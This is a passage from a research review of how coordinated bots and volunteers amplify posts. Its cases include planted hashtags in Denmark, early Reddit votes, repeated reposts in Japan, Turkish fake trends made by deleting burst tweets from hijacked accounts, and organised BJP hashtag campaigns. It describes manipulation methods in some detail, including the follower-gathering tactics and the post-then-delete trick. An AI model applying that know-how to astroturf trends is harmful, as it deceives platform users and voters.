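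Suppose a bot and a user named Carla retweet a politician. Three people then retweet the message after seeing it through the bot, and a fourth retweets it after seeing it through one of those three, for six retweets in total. If none of the four would have seen the message otherwise, removing the bot leaves only Carla's retweet. If all four would have found and retweeted it anyway, removing the bot leaves five. The bot therefore contributed between one and five retweets, and we can't narrow that range from the reconstructed path.

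Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, avoid this problem by measuring how well placed the coordinated accounts were. They count the ordinary users who retweeted directly after a coordinated account, then divide by the most that the same number of accounts could have had in any positions in the cascade. The bot in the example has three such users, and no other position has more, so it scores 100%, whereas in Carla's position it would have scored zero.

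They applied this measure to 4,116 cascades from the 2019 British election. Coordinated accounts sometimes scored highly in small cascades, but in larger ones they typically reached about 10% of the possible maximum, which does not mean they produced 10% of the retweets. The maximum is very hard to reach because the best positions usually include the author's own. The researchers also did not report how ordinary retweeters would have scored in the same cascades, so 10% could be quite normal.

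Di Marco and colleagues simulated how messages from state-backed operations that Twitter had already identified would spread through retweet networks. Each operation's accounts started with a message, and every account that received it had one 30% chance of passing it on to each of its past retweeters. They then repeated the simulation with the same number of starting accounts, chosen either at random or from the most central part of the network.

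The operations' accounts usually spread the message further than random accounts did. Most of the Iranian operations and one from Ecuador also did better than the most central accounts, while Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally did worse. The number of accounts in an operation had little to do with how it compared with the central accounts. The ranking of the three groups stayed much the same when the researchers changed the assumed chance that someone passes the message on from 30% to anything between 10% and 90%. Even 10% is probably far too high for a typical message.

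These networks contained only the operations' accounts, a control group that had used the same hashtags, and the accounts they retweeted, so an account central in them could have been obscure on Twitter as a whole. Di Marco and colleagues describe the results as estimates of "structural diffusion potential" and do not claim to have reconstructed how messages actually spread.

The simulation is also unsuited to bots that only amplify others, because coordinated accounts in it can reach only accounts that have retweeted them before. A bot that nobody has ever retweeted has no reach in the simulation, even if many people saw a politician's message through that bot.

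## Planted hashtags, early votes and repeated reposts: what a few accounts can add

Twitter's records cannot show how far a message would have spread without the bots that shared it. Some researchers have therefore run experiments in which they planted new hashtags or cast a single early vote on randomly chosen posts, then measured what other users did next. These experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect than retweet networks or simulations, although few of them focused on politics.

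### Thirty-nine bots in San Francisco

In 2014, students on a graduate course at the Technical University of Denmark built 39 Twitter bots that posed as people living around San Francisco. The bots gathered followers and then promoted eight hashtags that had never appeared on Twitter (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*).

Each bot had an invented personality and tweeted at hours when Californians are awake. To gain followers, each bot followed 100 to 200 accounts a day, choosing ones that had few followers or offered to follow back, and unfollowed those that had not followed it within 24 hours. The bots then targeted real users in the San Francisco area. When one of these users followed any of the bots, the other bots followed that user too, so many people came to follow several bots. By mid-November the bots had about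 25,000 followers in total, or at least 640 each on average.

The hashtags included #getyourflushot, #highfiveastranger and #blackfridaystories. Between 15 November and 2 December, the bots promoted each hashtag in four steps:

1. Each bot posted two tweets with the hashtag, based on text that people had written.
2. Each bot retweeted the first four tweets with the hashtag.
3. Each bot retweeted 15 tweets with the hashtag by accounts outside the group.
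4. Each bot liked every tweet with the hashtag.

The bots recorded when a follower retweeted one of these messages and how often they had exposed that follower to the hashtag beforehand.

### Simple and complex contagion

The experiment tested whether information spreads by simple or complex contagion. In simple contagion, each exposure has the same independent chance of causing transmission, as with many diseases. In complex contagion, people are unlikely to pass something on until they have seen it from several different sources.

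The simple model gives the chance that a follower retweets a message after the bots have posted N times:

Chance of a retweet = 1 − (1 − ρq)^N

Here q is the chance that the follower sees a given post, and ρ is the chance that they retweet a post they see. If q is 20% and ρ is 1%, twenty posts give a 3.9% chance of at least one retweet. The chance is the same whether one bot posts twenty times or ten bots post twice each.

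The complex model counts sources instead of posts. If a bot posts *a* times, the chance that the follower sees it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*a*. The chance of a retweet rises with the number of different bots whose posts the follower has seen, along an S-shaped curve that is steepest around a threshold.

A simplified example, with a single step in place of the curve, shows why this would favour a squad. Suppose Anna has a 0.1% chance of retweeting a hashtag after seeing it from one or two accounts, and a 10% chance after seeing it from three or more. If she follows one bot that posts the hashtag twenty times, she will almost certainly see it, but her chance of retweeting stays at about 0.1%. If she instead follows ten bots that post it twice each, the total is still twenty posts, but she has a 36% chance of seeing any given bot and a 76% chance of seeing at least three. Her chance of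 retweeting is then about 7.6%.

The advantage exists only among people who see posts from several members of the squad. A squad with overlapping followers would reach fewer people but might persuade more of them to join in. The Danish bots also retweeted one another, so people who followed only one bot still saw tweets by others.

### How strong the evidence for complex contagion is

The complex model fitted the data better at every value of q the researchers assumed. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which combines a measure of fit with a penalty for extra adjustable parameters. A gap of more than 10 points is conventionally considered very strong evidence. Most of the gaps were much larger, though they shrank when q was below 10%.

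This result shows which of two curves fits better, and the paper gives no headline figure for how many followers took up a hashtag. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review, reports that the probability of using a new hashtag "drastically increased" when people saw it from several bots and users. But the bots recorded retweets of their campaign messages, which take less effort than writing a tweet with the hashtag.

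The claim that different sources matter also has a problem. In the supplement to the preprint, Mønsted and colleagues mention that most bots took part only once in each campaign. If every bot had exposed a follower exactly once, the number of exposures would equal the number of sources, and the data could not show whether three posts from three bots work better than three from one bot. The comparison would depend only on the shapes of the two curves, and the S-shaped curve is much more flexible.

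According to a figure caption, the simple model's best fit was too low after a few exposures and too high after many. This is also puzzling, because people below a threshold respond less than expected, so a threshold would normally produce the opposite errors. The response may just have levelled off, which an S-shaped curve can also fit. Testing a third model with a threshold in the total number of exposures would have helped.

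People chose how many of the bots to follow, and someone who follows back eight strangers may also be quicker to retweet strangers. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign followers to get either three posts from one bot or one post from each of three bots.

Visibility is another possible explanation. Hodas and Lerman (2014), in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, compared Twitter with Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. They found that a message's position on the screen strongly affected whether people passed it on. Once they accounted for position, the response to repeated exposure was much simpler, and the chance of sharing rose steadily with the number of exposures. Several bots posting at different times may keep a hashtag near the top of a follower's feed for longer. The models of Mønsted and colleagues don't capture this effect because they give every tweet the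 same chance of being seen.

Other evidence on complex contagion is mixed. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* cites a controlled experiment by Damon Centola in which behaviours spread further and faster in clustered networks, where people's contacts know one another, than in random ones. This would be expected if people need confirmation from several contacts. But the article also cites a study of Digg in which clustering, combined with the effect of repeated exposure, limited how far stories spread.

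Complex contagion is therefore a plausible reason to use several bots rather than one very active account, but the Twitter experiment does not establish this. The experiment also did not compare the bots with 39 ordinary people posting the same messages. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude from their review that bots influence people compared with having no bots, but not necessarily more than humans would.

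### One early vote

On sites where users vote, a small group can vote before anyone else does. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) was the first large randomised test of the effect of early votes. Over five months, the researchers manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on an unnamed news site. They chose the comments at random, so differences in quality could not explain the results.

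A planted positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Some of the increase came from changed opinions and some from more people voting, on a site where users already tended to vote positively. Readers corrected planted negative votes. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that early ratings affect later ones.

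Reddit users can vote posts up or down. A similar experiment there randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Collins reports in *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* that one upvote raised a post's final score by 11%, while one downvote lowered it by 5.2%. Delaying the vote made little difference.

The effect on very successful posts looks larger. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that posts given the extra upvote were 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases in small probabilities. If one post in 1,000 normally reached a score of 2,000, the upvote would raise the rate to about 1.25 in 1,000. With roughly 31,000 posts in each group, 39 posts would reach that score instead of 31, a difference that chance could easily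 produce. The estimate is more reliable if such scores were more common than in this example.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the increase to visibility. Reddit's default ranking favours posts that get votes quickly, so an early vote leads more people to see the post, and some of them vote too. By a common rule of thumb, about 90% of users only read, so a small minority decides what the majority sees. The planted votes had no significant positive effect on Reddit comments, unlike on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied, so an early vote may work on some sites but not others.

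Carman, Koerber and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting*, applied the idea to politics by boosting both political and non-political threads. The two larger experiments are better for estimating the effect of a single vote, but we can't infer from either what twenty votes would do, since the effect may not grow in proportion to the number of votes. Twenty votes might push a post past a point where many more people see it, or most of them might make no difference because the post would have succeeded anyway.

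### Bought votes and busy forums

Evidence of larger pushes comes from less controlled examples. The journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two invented stories onto Reddit's front page for under $200, according to SiliconANGLE's *Move over, Facebook* (2016). In The Next Web (2017), the firm Hack PR describes buying upvotes for an article that became the most popular on r/politics, a large subreddit for American politics. The firm says it repeated the process whenever another outlet covered the story, and counted more than 50 outlets covering it within days.

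This shows that bought votes can accompany success in a contested political forum, but a PR firm has good reason to exaggerate what it can do. The firm had also sent the Reddit link to more than 20,000 media contacts, which could explain much of the coverage. There was no comparison with similar articles that got no bought votes.

The size of the forum probably matters a lot. Vice reported on researchers who used 50 fake accounts to manipulate votes. They easily got posts to the front page of r/netsec, a subreddit about computer security, but had less success on r/worldnews, where far more people were active. They could still lower the scores of posts there, in one case from 70 points to 30. Fifty accounts could cause that drop with their own votes, so it isn't evidence that they influenced anyone else's.

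The researchers advised downvoting a post as soon as it appears, so that its score falls below the level at which users see it. A small group's downvotes could then be effective even if people who saw the post would have corrected them.

### Reposting the same post again and again

A single account on X can repost something, undo the repost and repost it again, which puts the same post back into its followers' timelines. Toya and colleagues looked for this behaviour in their 4.43 billion reposts from Japanese X. They counted an account as a repeater if it reposted the same post at least three times.

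Repeated reposting was rare, occurring in only 0.2% of pairs of an account and a post it had reposted. But it occurred on 895,086 posts, and one account reposted a single post more than 4,400 times. The 8,685 accounts that each repeatedly reposted at least 100 different posts were responsible for 88% of the account-post pairs that met the threshold.

The researchers measured attention by the number of different accounts that reacted to a post. This measure leaves out people who saw the post without reacting, but one account cannot inflate it by reposting repeatedly. A simple count of reposts would have made 7,723 posts look popular, although repeats made up more than nine tenths of their reposts and typically only one account had reacted.

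To estimate what repeated reposts added, Toya and colleagues matched posts that had them in their first hours with posts that had none. The matched posts had started at the same hour of the day and grown in the same way up to that point. The researchers also estimated each repeater's reach from how many accounts usually reacted after it reposted something else once.

Posts whose main repeater had low reach drew a little over 40% as many reacting accounts as the matched posts. When the main repeater had high reach, posts with repeats in the first hour drew about 30% more reacting accounts than the matched posts, but this lead disappeared when the researchers used the first three hours instead. Across all posts with repeats in the first hour, doubling the repeater's reach was associated with about 17% more reacting accounts, and doubling the number of repeats with about 15% fewer.

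Accounts with few followers may be most persistent when a post they care about is failing, so the difference between repeated posts and others does not show that repeating harms a post. Toya and colleagues therefore also compared repeated posts with posts that an account of similar reach had reposted only once, and most of the difference vanished. Repeated posts were about 20% larger than those reposted once when the repeats came in the first hour, and within about 6% of them for longer periods.

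In that comparison, posts that several accounts had repeated were about 10% to 30% larger. This may mean that several accounts can add more than one, perhaps because each has its own followers, but several accounts are also more likely to repeat a post that is already growing. At most about 7% of posts with repeats had a suitable match, so the results may not hold for the rest.

Most of the repeating had nothing to do with politics. Where groups of habitual repeaters converged on a post, 98% of their repeats went to posts written only in Chinese characters, mostly commercial spam. About 151,000 posts contained political or election terms, and 81% of these had just one repeater, who typically reposted the post three to nine times. Another 6,589 political posts attracted a group of habitual repeaters, typically of four accounts. Groups this small could be bots working together, but they showed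 no sign of acting at the same moment and may just be a few enthusiasts.

### Comparing the effects

| Study | Push | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | One positive vote on a comment | Final rating | +25% |
| Collins, on the Reddit experiment | One upvote on a post | Final score | +11% |
| Collins, on the Reddit experiment | One downvote on a post | Final score | −5.2% |
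| Toya and colleagues | Repeated reposts instead of a single one | Different accounts reacting within a week | −6% to +20% |

The votes were assigned at random, so they caused the differences in the first three rows, but the repost figures may partly reflect which posts people chose to repeat. The outcomes also differ, since a score counts votes and the last row counts accounts. Even so, it makes sense that a first vote would add more than a tenth repost. The vote arrives when a post has almost no other votes, and on Reddit it can change which strangers see the post. A repeated repost mostly reaches the same followers again. The Japanese data also include only posts in threads with at least 1,000 reactions, where one more repost probably matters little.

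The spread of harmless hashtags is a poor guide to an election, because an idea such as high-fiving strangers has no opponents campaigning against it, and retweeting it does not reveal which side someone is on. People may need more confirmation before they share something controversial, which would help a small group of bots if complex contagion is real, meaning that people need to see something from several sources before they share it. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* cites a study of protest recruitment on Twitter that supports complex contagion, but observational data cannot easily show that people influenced one another.

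Bots in an election would also face more competition. The Danish students chose hashtags that nobody else was using, so their bots supplied nearly all the early exposure. In a national campaign, posts from the same 39 bots would be a tiny part of what people see. They might do better in a local race or with a new slogan. The effect of early votes may be just as hard to generalise about, because Muchnik and colleagues found that it varied by topic and by whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

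### Experimenting on people who have not consented

These experiments worked partly because the people involved did not know about them. An ethics board at Indiana University approved the study by Mønsted and colleagues, who describe their hashtags as positive messages. That description is fair for flu shots but less so for #BanksySF, which spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The paper does not mention asking followers for consent or telling them afterwards that the accounts were bots. The team also checked the bots with detection software to make sure they seemed human.

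A random vote is a much smaller deception, but it still changes what other people read, and a downvote can reduce an author's readership. The researchers with the 50 fake accounts apologised after their work became public. Facebook had also been criticised for an experiment in which its researchers reduced the positive or negative posts in people's feeds and found that this changed the emotional tone of what those people wrote.

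An ethics committee's approval does not settle whether an experiment is acceptable. In 2025 it emerged that researchers had secretly tested AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Ho (2025) reported that the university's ethics committee had advised in advance that participants "should be informed as much as possible" and that the researchers should follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not legally binding.

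Tsvetkova and colleagues recommend that researchers intervene as little as possible and use covert bots only where such bots already operate, without doing anything unusual or harmful. These recommendations would allow an experiment with ordinary hashtags on X, but they would make it hard to justify testing whether a group of bots can promote a false claim about a candidate in the week before an election.

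## Turkey, 2015 to 2021: automated accounts that made keywords trend

From 2015, operators in Turkey used automated accounts to put slogans, advertisements and political messages on Twitter's trending list, often for paying customers. Hundreds or thousands of accounts posted the same keyword almost simultaneously and deleted their tweets within minutes, but the keyword still appeared on the list.

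Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues did the first large study of this practice in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019, last updated in 2021). They found 19,485 keywords that such bursts had promoted between June 2015 and September 2019, and 108,682 accounts that had taken part.

### Why deleted tweets counted

Twitter updated its trending list every five minutes, using recent tweets. It did not check whether those tweets still existed, so deleted tweets still counted and could make a keyword seem more popular than it was.

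The researchers could compare when the operators deleted their tweets with when the keyword reached the trends list for 1,650 fake trends. In 71% of these cases, the operators had deleted all their tweets before the keyword started trending. This left customers an empty results page to fill with their own posts, and hid the burst of tweets from other users and most researchers.

### Finding the bursts

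Nobody can search for tweets after they are deleted, so Elmas and colleagues used the Internet Archive's copy of a 1% sample of all tweets, saved as they appeared. The sample included notices showing when tweets were deleted, and Twitter confirmed that these meant deletions by users, not removals by the company. The researchers matched the sample with a record of everything that had trended in Turkey since July 2013.

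To learn what to look for, the researchers created an account and signed it up for a scheme that promised free followers but stole users' passwords. Over the next six months, somebody else used the account to post and delete 563 tweets containing keywords that were about to trend. Apart from the keyword, each tweet was a string of random dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel".

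People rarely write like this, so a simple rule could find the bursts. The researchers counted a trend as fake if the sample contained at least four deleted nonsense tweets with the keyword and more than 45% of all the nonsense tweets with that keyword had been deleted. In a test on 851 trends, the rule found 98.9% of the fake ones and raised no false alarms. The test was partly circular, because the people who labelled the trends had also looked for bursts of deleted nonsense. It therefore doesn't show that the rule can find other types of fake trend.

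Elmas and colleagues examined about 2,000 trends by hand, one for each day with enough data. They found 182 of the type described here. Another 280, mostly from before 2017, were started by cruder automated tweets that were not deleted.

### Half of the top five

Between 18 June and 1 September 2019, the researchers recorded the top 50 trends in Turkey and worldwide every five minutes. On an average day, fake trends made up 47.5% of the keywords that reached Turkey's top five and 26.7% of those that reached its top ten. They also made up 19.7% of the keywords in the global top ten. Their share of Turkey's top five peaked at 68.4% four days before Istanbul repeated its mayoral election on 23 June.

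Others soon mistakenly applied these figures to all trends. Examples are Hürriyet Daily News' *Half of Twitter trending topics in Turkey fake* and *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), published by the researchers' own university, EPFL. The 47% figure covers only the top five trends during one summer that began with an important election. Fake trends made up 6.6% of the whole top 50 between June 2015 and September 2019. That is probably too low, because the 1% sample contained no tweets for some trends.

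Fake trends also behaved differently from other trends:

| | Fake trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time between the tweets and arrival on the list | about 5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| First position on the list | usually in the top five, most often first | spread almost evenly over the top 50 |
| Median time on the list | 105 minutes | 60 minutes (top-ten trends only) |

Five minutes was the shortest time in which a keyword could reach the trends list. The speed is good evidence that the bursts caused the trends, because there was hardly any earlier discussion that could have caused them. It is less clear why fake trends stayed on the list longer. Part of the reason may be that they mostly arrived at night, when fewer new topics were competing with them, while other trends mostly arrived in the morning. Operators also sometimes promoted the same keyword again, which may have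 extended its stay.

### Three hashtags

A place on the list made a keyword visible, but what happened next varied greatly.

#İstanbulunUmuduİmamoğlu ("İmamoğlu, Istanbul's hope") supported Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition candidate in the repeated election. A burst at 17:11 started the trend. Popular users then adopted the hashtag, got many retweets and brought it to a wider public.

#SuriyelilerDefolsun ("Syrians get out") reached the list through a burst on 3 September 2018 and caused widespread anger. News media discussed it, and users of Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish site where people write entries about any topic, added 265 entries. Much of the attention was critical, but a tweet that condemns a hashtag still contains it and can help to keep it trending. Several academic studies treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling, because the tweets that started it were no longer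 there to find.

#SamsununAdresiMacellanCafe advertised a café in the city of Samsun. Nobody joined in. The sample contains only the coordinated tweets and their deletions, and the hashtag stayed on the list because the operators repeated the burst.

In all three cases the bots made the hashtags more visible, but only the first two hashtags attracted engagement from real people. The bots may not explain the success of İmamoğlu's hashtag, because he was a popular candidate in the last days of a campaign and his supporters might have made the slogan trend anyway. Measuring what the bots added would require an estimate of how many people would have used the hashtag if it had never trended, which Schlessinger and colleagues attempted for the Indian campaigns. Elmas and colleagues write that the extent of the impact is unclear.

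The same problem affects #ÇünküÇaldılar ("Because they stole"), which was used to accuse the opposition of stealing the first Istanbul election. The hashtag received 352 entries on Ekşi Sözlük, and some news media presented it as a grassroots campaign. But pro-government groups had organised the campaign openly, and İmamoğlu's rival, Binali Yıldırım, joined in, so the burst was only one of several things that could have made the hashtag popular. İmamoğlu won the repeated election, so the hashtag evidently did not achieve its main purpose.

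### How many accounts one trend needed

A single trend needed far fewer accounts than the total of 108,682, which covers more than four years, thousands of keywords and several operators.

Four tweets in a 1% sample correspond to about 400 tweets overall, so the rule was designed to find bursts of roughly that size or larger. Because sampling is random, the rule can miss larger bursts and catch smaller ones. If each tweet has an independent 1% chance of inclusion, a burst of 400 leaves at least four tweets in the sample 57% of the time. The chance is 96% for a burst of 800, 14% for 200 and 2% for 100.

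This affects the paper's estimated success rate of 94.8%. Elmas and colleagues estimated it by looking for hashtags that a burst had promoted but that did not trend that day or the next. They found 1,085, compared with about 21,000 fake hashtags that did trend. A failed burst of 100 tweets would almost never appear in these data. Successful small bursts would be missing too, but small bursts presumably fail more often, so the true success rate was probably lower. Elmas and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

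The bursts the researchers studied by hand were mostly much larger than the minimum. The 182 fake trends averaged 31 tweets each in the sample, which implies about 3,000 in total, although some keywords may have had more than one burst in a day. The researchers had also excluded trends with fewer than ten tweets in the sample, which removed most of the small bursts.

*Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023), a later study, provides better evidence about small bursts. In 2022 Elmas followed 5,000 of the accounts live and saved the tweets about each keyword before the operators could delete them. For 72 trends in the second half of May, he labelled 11,091 tweets as part of a burst, or about 154 per trend. That average is well below 400, although some tweets may be missing and the paper does not report how high each keyword ranked.

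In the clearest single case, on 15 February 2023, two hundred bots posted a phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within the same minute, then deleted their tweets. The phrase reached first place on the trends list in Turkey and eighth worldwide, although Turkey was the only country where it was trending. A phrase could therefore trend worldwide because of a very short burst of activity in one country.

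At least once, 200 accounts were enough to make a keyword trend. The minimum is unknown and probably varied with the time of day and what else people were discussing. The evidence does not cover groups as small as the Italian squad of 22 bots. Each account in a Turkish burst posted the keyword only once, so 22 bots would have supplied about a tenth as many tweets as the 200 did.

### Accounts that belonged to real people

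Many of the accounts probably belonged to real people. Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 accounts that were still active in March 2019. About 300 looked abandoned, and another 157 did nothing visible except retweet. But 486, almost half, wrote original tweets and had conversations with other users. The researchers suspect that the operators had partly taken over most or all of these 486 accounts from real users.

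The best evidence comes from political slogans. In this group, 104 accounts had used a slogan of İmamoğlu's campaign in tweets that were still visible. But the deleted tweets included slogans such as "We love Erdoğan", which 43 accounts had posted, and others that linked the opposition to terrorism. Few people would campaign for the opposition and also praise the president.

The researchers also contacted 13 account owners, eight through Twitter and the others through Instagram or Facebook. Some did not know that anyone else was using their account. Others knew but could not stop it, or did not think it mattered much because the tweets disappeared so quickly.

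A hijacked account posts automatically for a few minutes at a time and is used normally by its owner for the rest of the day, which makes it very hard to detect. Botometer relies on what is visible on a profile, which in these cases is mostly what the owner wrote. Gallwitz and Kreil checked accounts by hand, which would have the same weakness. The Turkish accounts are also nearly a counterexample to their remark that they had never seen a credible malicious social bot, although tweets made of random words hardly imitate a person.

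The later study suggests that most of the accounts were no longer in daily use. Elmas found that 87% had posted their last visible tweet at least a month before their last known burst. Some may have been stolen from people who had stopped using Twitter, and others may have been fake from the start.

These accounts would also not have met the criteria that Graells-Garrido and Baeza-Yates used in Chile, which required a recent registration date. Among the Turkish accounts that still existed in February 2023, 65% first took part in a burst more than a year after they were created, and only 14% did so within three months.

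### The trade in trends

Agencies in Turkey sold places on the trending list quite openly. Turkish journalists interviewed some of them, and the agencies even advertised their services through fake trends. Elmas and colleagues sorted the 6,566 keywords from 2019 by topic:

| Topic | Keywords | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, mostly for betting sites | 2,131 | 32% |
| Miscellaneous, including TV shows and people's names | 1,730 | 26% |
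| Appeals to the government, for example for jobs or pardons | 1,219 | 19% |
| Party politics | 802 | 12% |
| Slogans of three religious groups | 592 | 9% |
| Boycotts | 92 | 1% |

Of the 802 political keywords, 472 supported the governing AKP or attacked its opponents, while 118 supported the main opposition party, the CHP, and its candidates. But the same accounts often promoted both sides. The researchers linked accounts that had taken part in the same bursts and found six communities, one of which had promoted 80 trends for the CHP and 80 for the AKP. Four communities were still active by September 2019, which suggests there were at most four operators.

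We therefore cannot tell from the accounts who paid for a trend. Even when a slogan helped a party, the party may not have ordered it. The customer could have been a candidate's staff, an enthusiastic supporter or a businessman hoping for favours.

Opponents sometimes bought trends against each other. When Istanbul's taxi drivers campaigned against Uber with slogans such as "Pirate Uber must shut down", somebody used the same method to promote "We love Uber". ÇiftlikBank, a fraudulent investment scheme that pretended to be a farming company, used fake trends 29 times to look like a growing business. Its founder fled in 2018 with $129 million, though nobody knows how much of that money the trends helped him collect.

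Low prices were probably a large part of the appeal of fake trends. According to press reports cited by Elmas and colleagues, Twitter charged $200,000 for an official promoted trend in 2013, while a fake trend in Saudi Arabia cost about £150 in 2020. The figures come from different countries and years, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

Paid hashtag campaigns also existed outside Turkey. People in Kenya told Mozilla that the campaign group CitizenGO had sent them money, content and instructions over WhatsApp. CitizenGO did not respond to Mozilla's questions. Twitter suspended more than 240 accounts after seeing the research in February 2022. The deletion trick seemed to be limited to Turkey in 2019, when a search of trends in other languages found no clear cases, but by 2023 Elmas had also observed it in Brazil and the United States.

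### Suspensions and replacements

The 2023 study extended the list to 212,916 accounts. Of the 195,116 that Elmas found in the 1% sample, 59% still existed in February 2023, Twitter had suspended 22%, and the rest had disappeared, perhaps because their owners had closed them.

About 40% of accounts were gone, whether Elmas had seen them in one burst or in more than twenty. Large numbers of accounts disappeared or stopped working at the same time. Elmas counts six such purges in the abstract and seven in the introduction. He infers that Twitter caused them, which is plausible, but an operator who lost access to a stolen database of passwords could produce the same pattern.

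The operators usually replaced old accounts quickly. For example, after more than 10,000 accounts stopped taking part in October and November 2021, the operators brought in others that had existed since 2020 without joining any known burst. Elmas concludes that operators kept accounts in reserve or bought them from someone who did. Although 200 accounts can be enough for a trend, a large pool allowed the operators to serve many customers and keep working after a purge, which may be the main reason they had so many.

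The purges did have some effect. The table gives the average share of fake trends among the daily top five in Turkey:

| Period | Share of the top five |
|---|---|
| June–September 2019 | 47% |
| 2020 | 21% |
| November 2020 | 11% |
| January–November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |
| Early April 2023 | between 9% and 35%, lowest at weekends |

Elmas warns that these are underestimates but argues that the limits of the sample should not affect the trend over time. That holds only if bursts stayed the same size. If they shrank from about 3,000 tweets to about 150, as the averages from the two studies suggest, the rule would have missed a growing share of fake trends. A burst of 154 tweets has about a 7% chance of leaving at least four in the sample. Smaller bursts could therefore explain part of the decline in detected fake trends after 2019.

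### Twitter's response

Elmas and colleagues reported the flaw to Twitter in July 2019 and again in June 2020. According to EPFL, Twitter acknowledged the flaw both times. The company declined to make changes after the first report and did not answer the researchers' follow-up emails after the second. Elmas still observed the bursts in April 2023, a month before Turkey's presidential election.

Suspending accounts was an awkward remedy because it punished people whose passwords had been stolen. The researchers proposed that Twitter ignore deleted tweets when calculating trends, or lower a keyword's rank for each deletion. Either change would have made the bursts much less useful without harming the accounts' owners. Twitter may have had reasons for making neither change that it never explained, but they are hard to guess.

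Twitter may already have been able to recognise some of the manipulation. Fake trends had more surviving tweets in the 1% sample than other trends (a median of 166 compared with 64), but Twitter's published estimate of how many tweets they had was lower (18,000 compared with 27,000). The company may have filtered out suspicious tweets when it counted a trend's volume, but not when it decided what should trend.

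In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it described as a centrally managed network, some of them hijacked. Researchers at Stanford linked the network to the youth wing of the AKP. The removed accounts included 77 that Elmas and colleagues had studied. Judging by their visible tweets, only five of the 77 looked pro-government, eight were openly against the government, and most of the others seemed apolitical. This fits the evidence that many owners had no say in what their accounts promoted.

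### Trends on X in 2025 and 2026

The figures for April 2023 seem to be the latest published measurement of fake trends in Turkey. Elmas's method depends on a live stream of tweets and deletions, and researchers lost free access to that stream the same year. So it is unclear whether X still counts deleted posts toward trends, or how common fake trends are now.

By default, X personalises trends for each user, and people see the topics that are popular in a particular place only if they select a location, according to *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026). This should reduce how many people see any one fake trend in the app, but local lists also reach people outside it. For example, Kasapoğlu (2026), in *21 Ekim 2026 X trendleri* ("X trends for 21 October 2026"), presented the day's ten most popular topics in Turkey as news. They included a football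 match and hashtags promoted by investors, though there is no evidence that anyone had faked these trends.

The Turkish authorities say they look for "artificial agendas" and bot accounts as they appear. They blocked 6,644 social media accounts in the first seven months of 2026, most of them on X, according to Haberler's *Siber vatanda 7 ayda 6 bin 644 terör ve dezenformasyon hesabına engel* (2026). They linked more than half of these accounts to the movement they blame for the 2016 coup attempt, and accused the rest of spreading disinformation. The total is therefore a poor measure of the number of fake trends. The government is also not a neutral judge of such trends, since it benefited from many of them in 2019.

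The trade in fake popularity continues in other forms. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic linked an Istanbul firm, BBS Bilişim Teknolojileri, to a system for selling political influence in Malaysia. According to 12punto's *Anthropic'ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026), the system had more than 1,000 fake X accounts that could raise the views and engagement of chosen posts. The firm denies the allegations. The system's records include a request for a million artificial views of a post by Malaysia's prime minister, but Anthropic could not confirm that the system delivered the views, and found no evidence that he, his party or his government had ordered the operation.

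## India, 2019: party volunteers who made hashtags trend, and what trending added

During India's general election of April and May 2019, volunteers for the governing party, the BJP, regularly got hashtags onto Twitter's trending list by posting pre-written tweets from organisers at an agreed time.

For *#Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 public WhatsApp groups that supported the BJP or Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They searched the groups for messages that named a hashtag and linked to a Google document, and found direct evidence of 75 hashtag campaigns.

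One campaign began on 19 March at 8:41 a.m., when the 250 members of a group called "Congress-free India" received a request to start tweeting at 9 with the hashtag #ModiMeinHaiDum, a slogan about Modi's strength. (Congress is the BJP's main rival.) The request included a link to a document containing 100 ready-written tweets. By 9:05, 68 accounts had posted almost 500 tweets from it. By 9:30 the hashtag had 4,800 tweets and was trending across India, and it kept trending until 5 p.m.

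According to Jakesch and colleagues, 69 of the 75 campaign hashtags reached the national trending list. Schlessinger and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same researchers, later counted 62 that were trending on the day of the campaign. Either figure is more reliable than the estimated success rate for the Turkish bursts, because the researchers found the Indian campaigns through their invitations, which exist whether or not a hashtag trends.

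### How many people a campaign needed

In each campaign, an average of 141 accounts posted about eight ready-written tweets each. The researchers had expected far more accounts, because press reports and party officials had described tens of thousands of WhatsApp groups. Most of the 4,750 participants joined only one or two campaigns, which suggests they were neither paid staff nor bots.

The 3% of participants who joined more than five campaigns posted 21% of the ready-written tweets. Fifty accounts joined more than ten campaigns. Sixteen of these belonged to self-described members of the BJP's social media wing, known as the IT cell, and six were official accounts of prominent BJP politicians.

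So we can't conclude that any 141 people could have done the same. The party's Haryana branch alone posted 165 ready-written tweets, and the party's national account also used some of the hashtags. That account had 17.4 million followers by 2022, an audience far larger than a squad of bots has.

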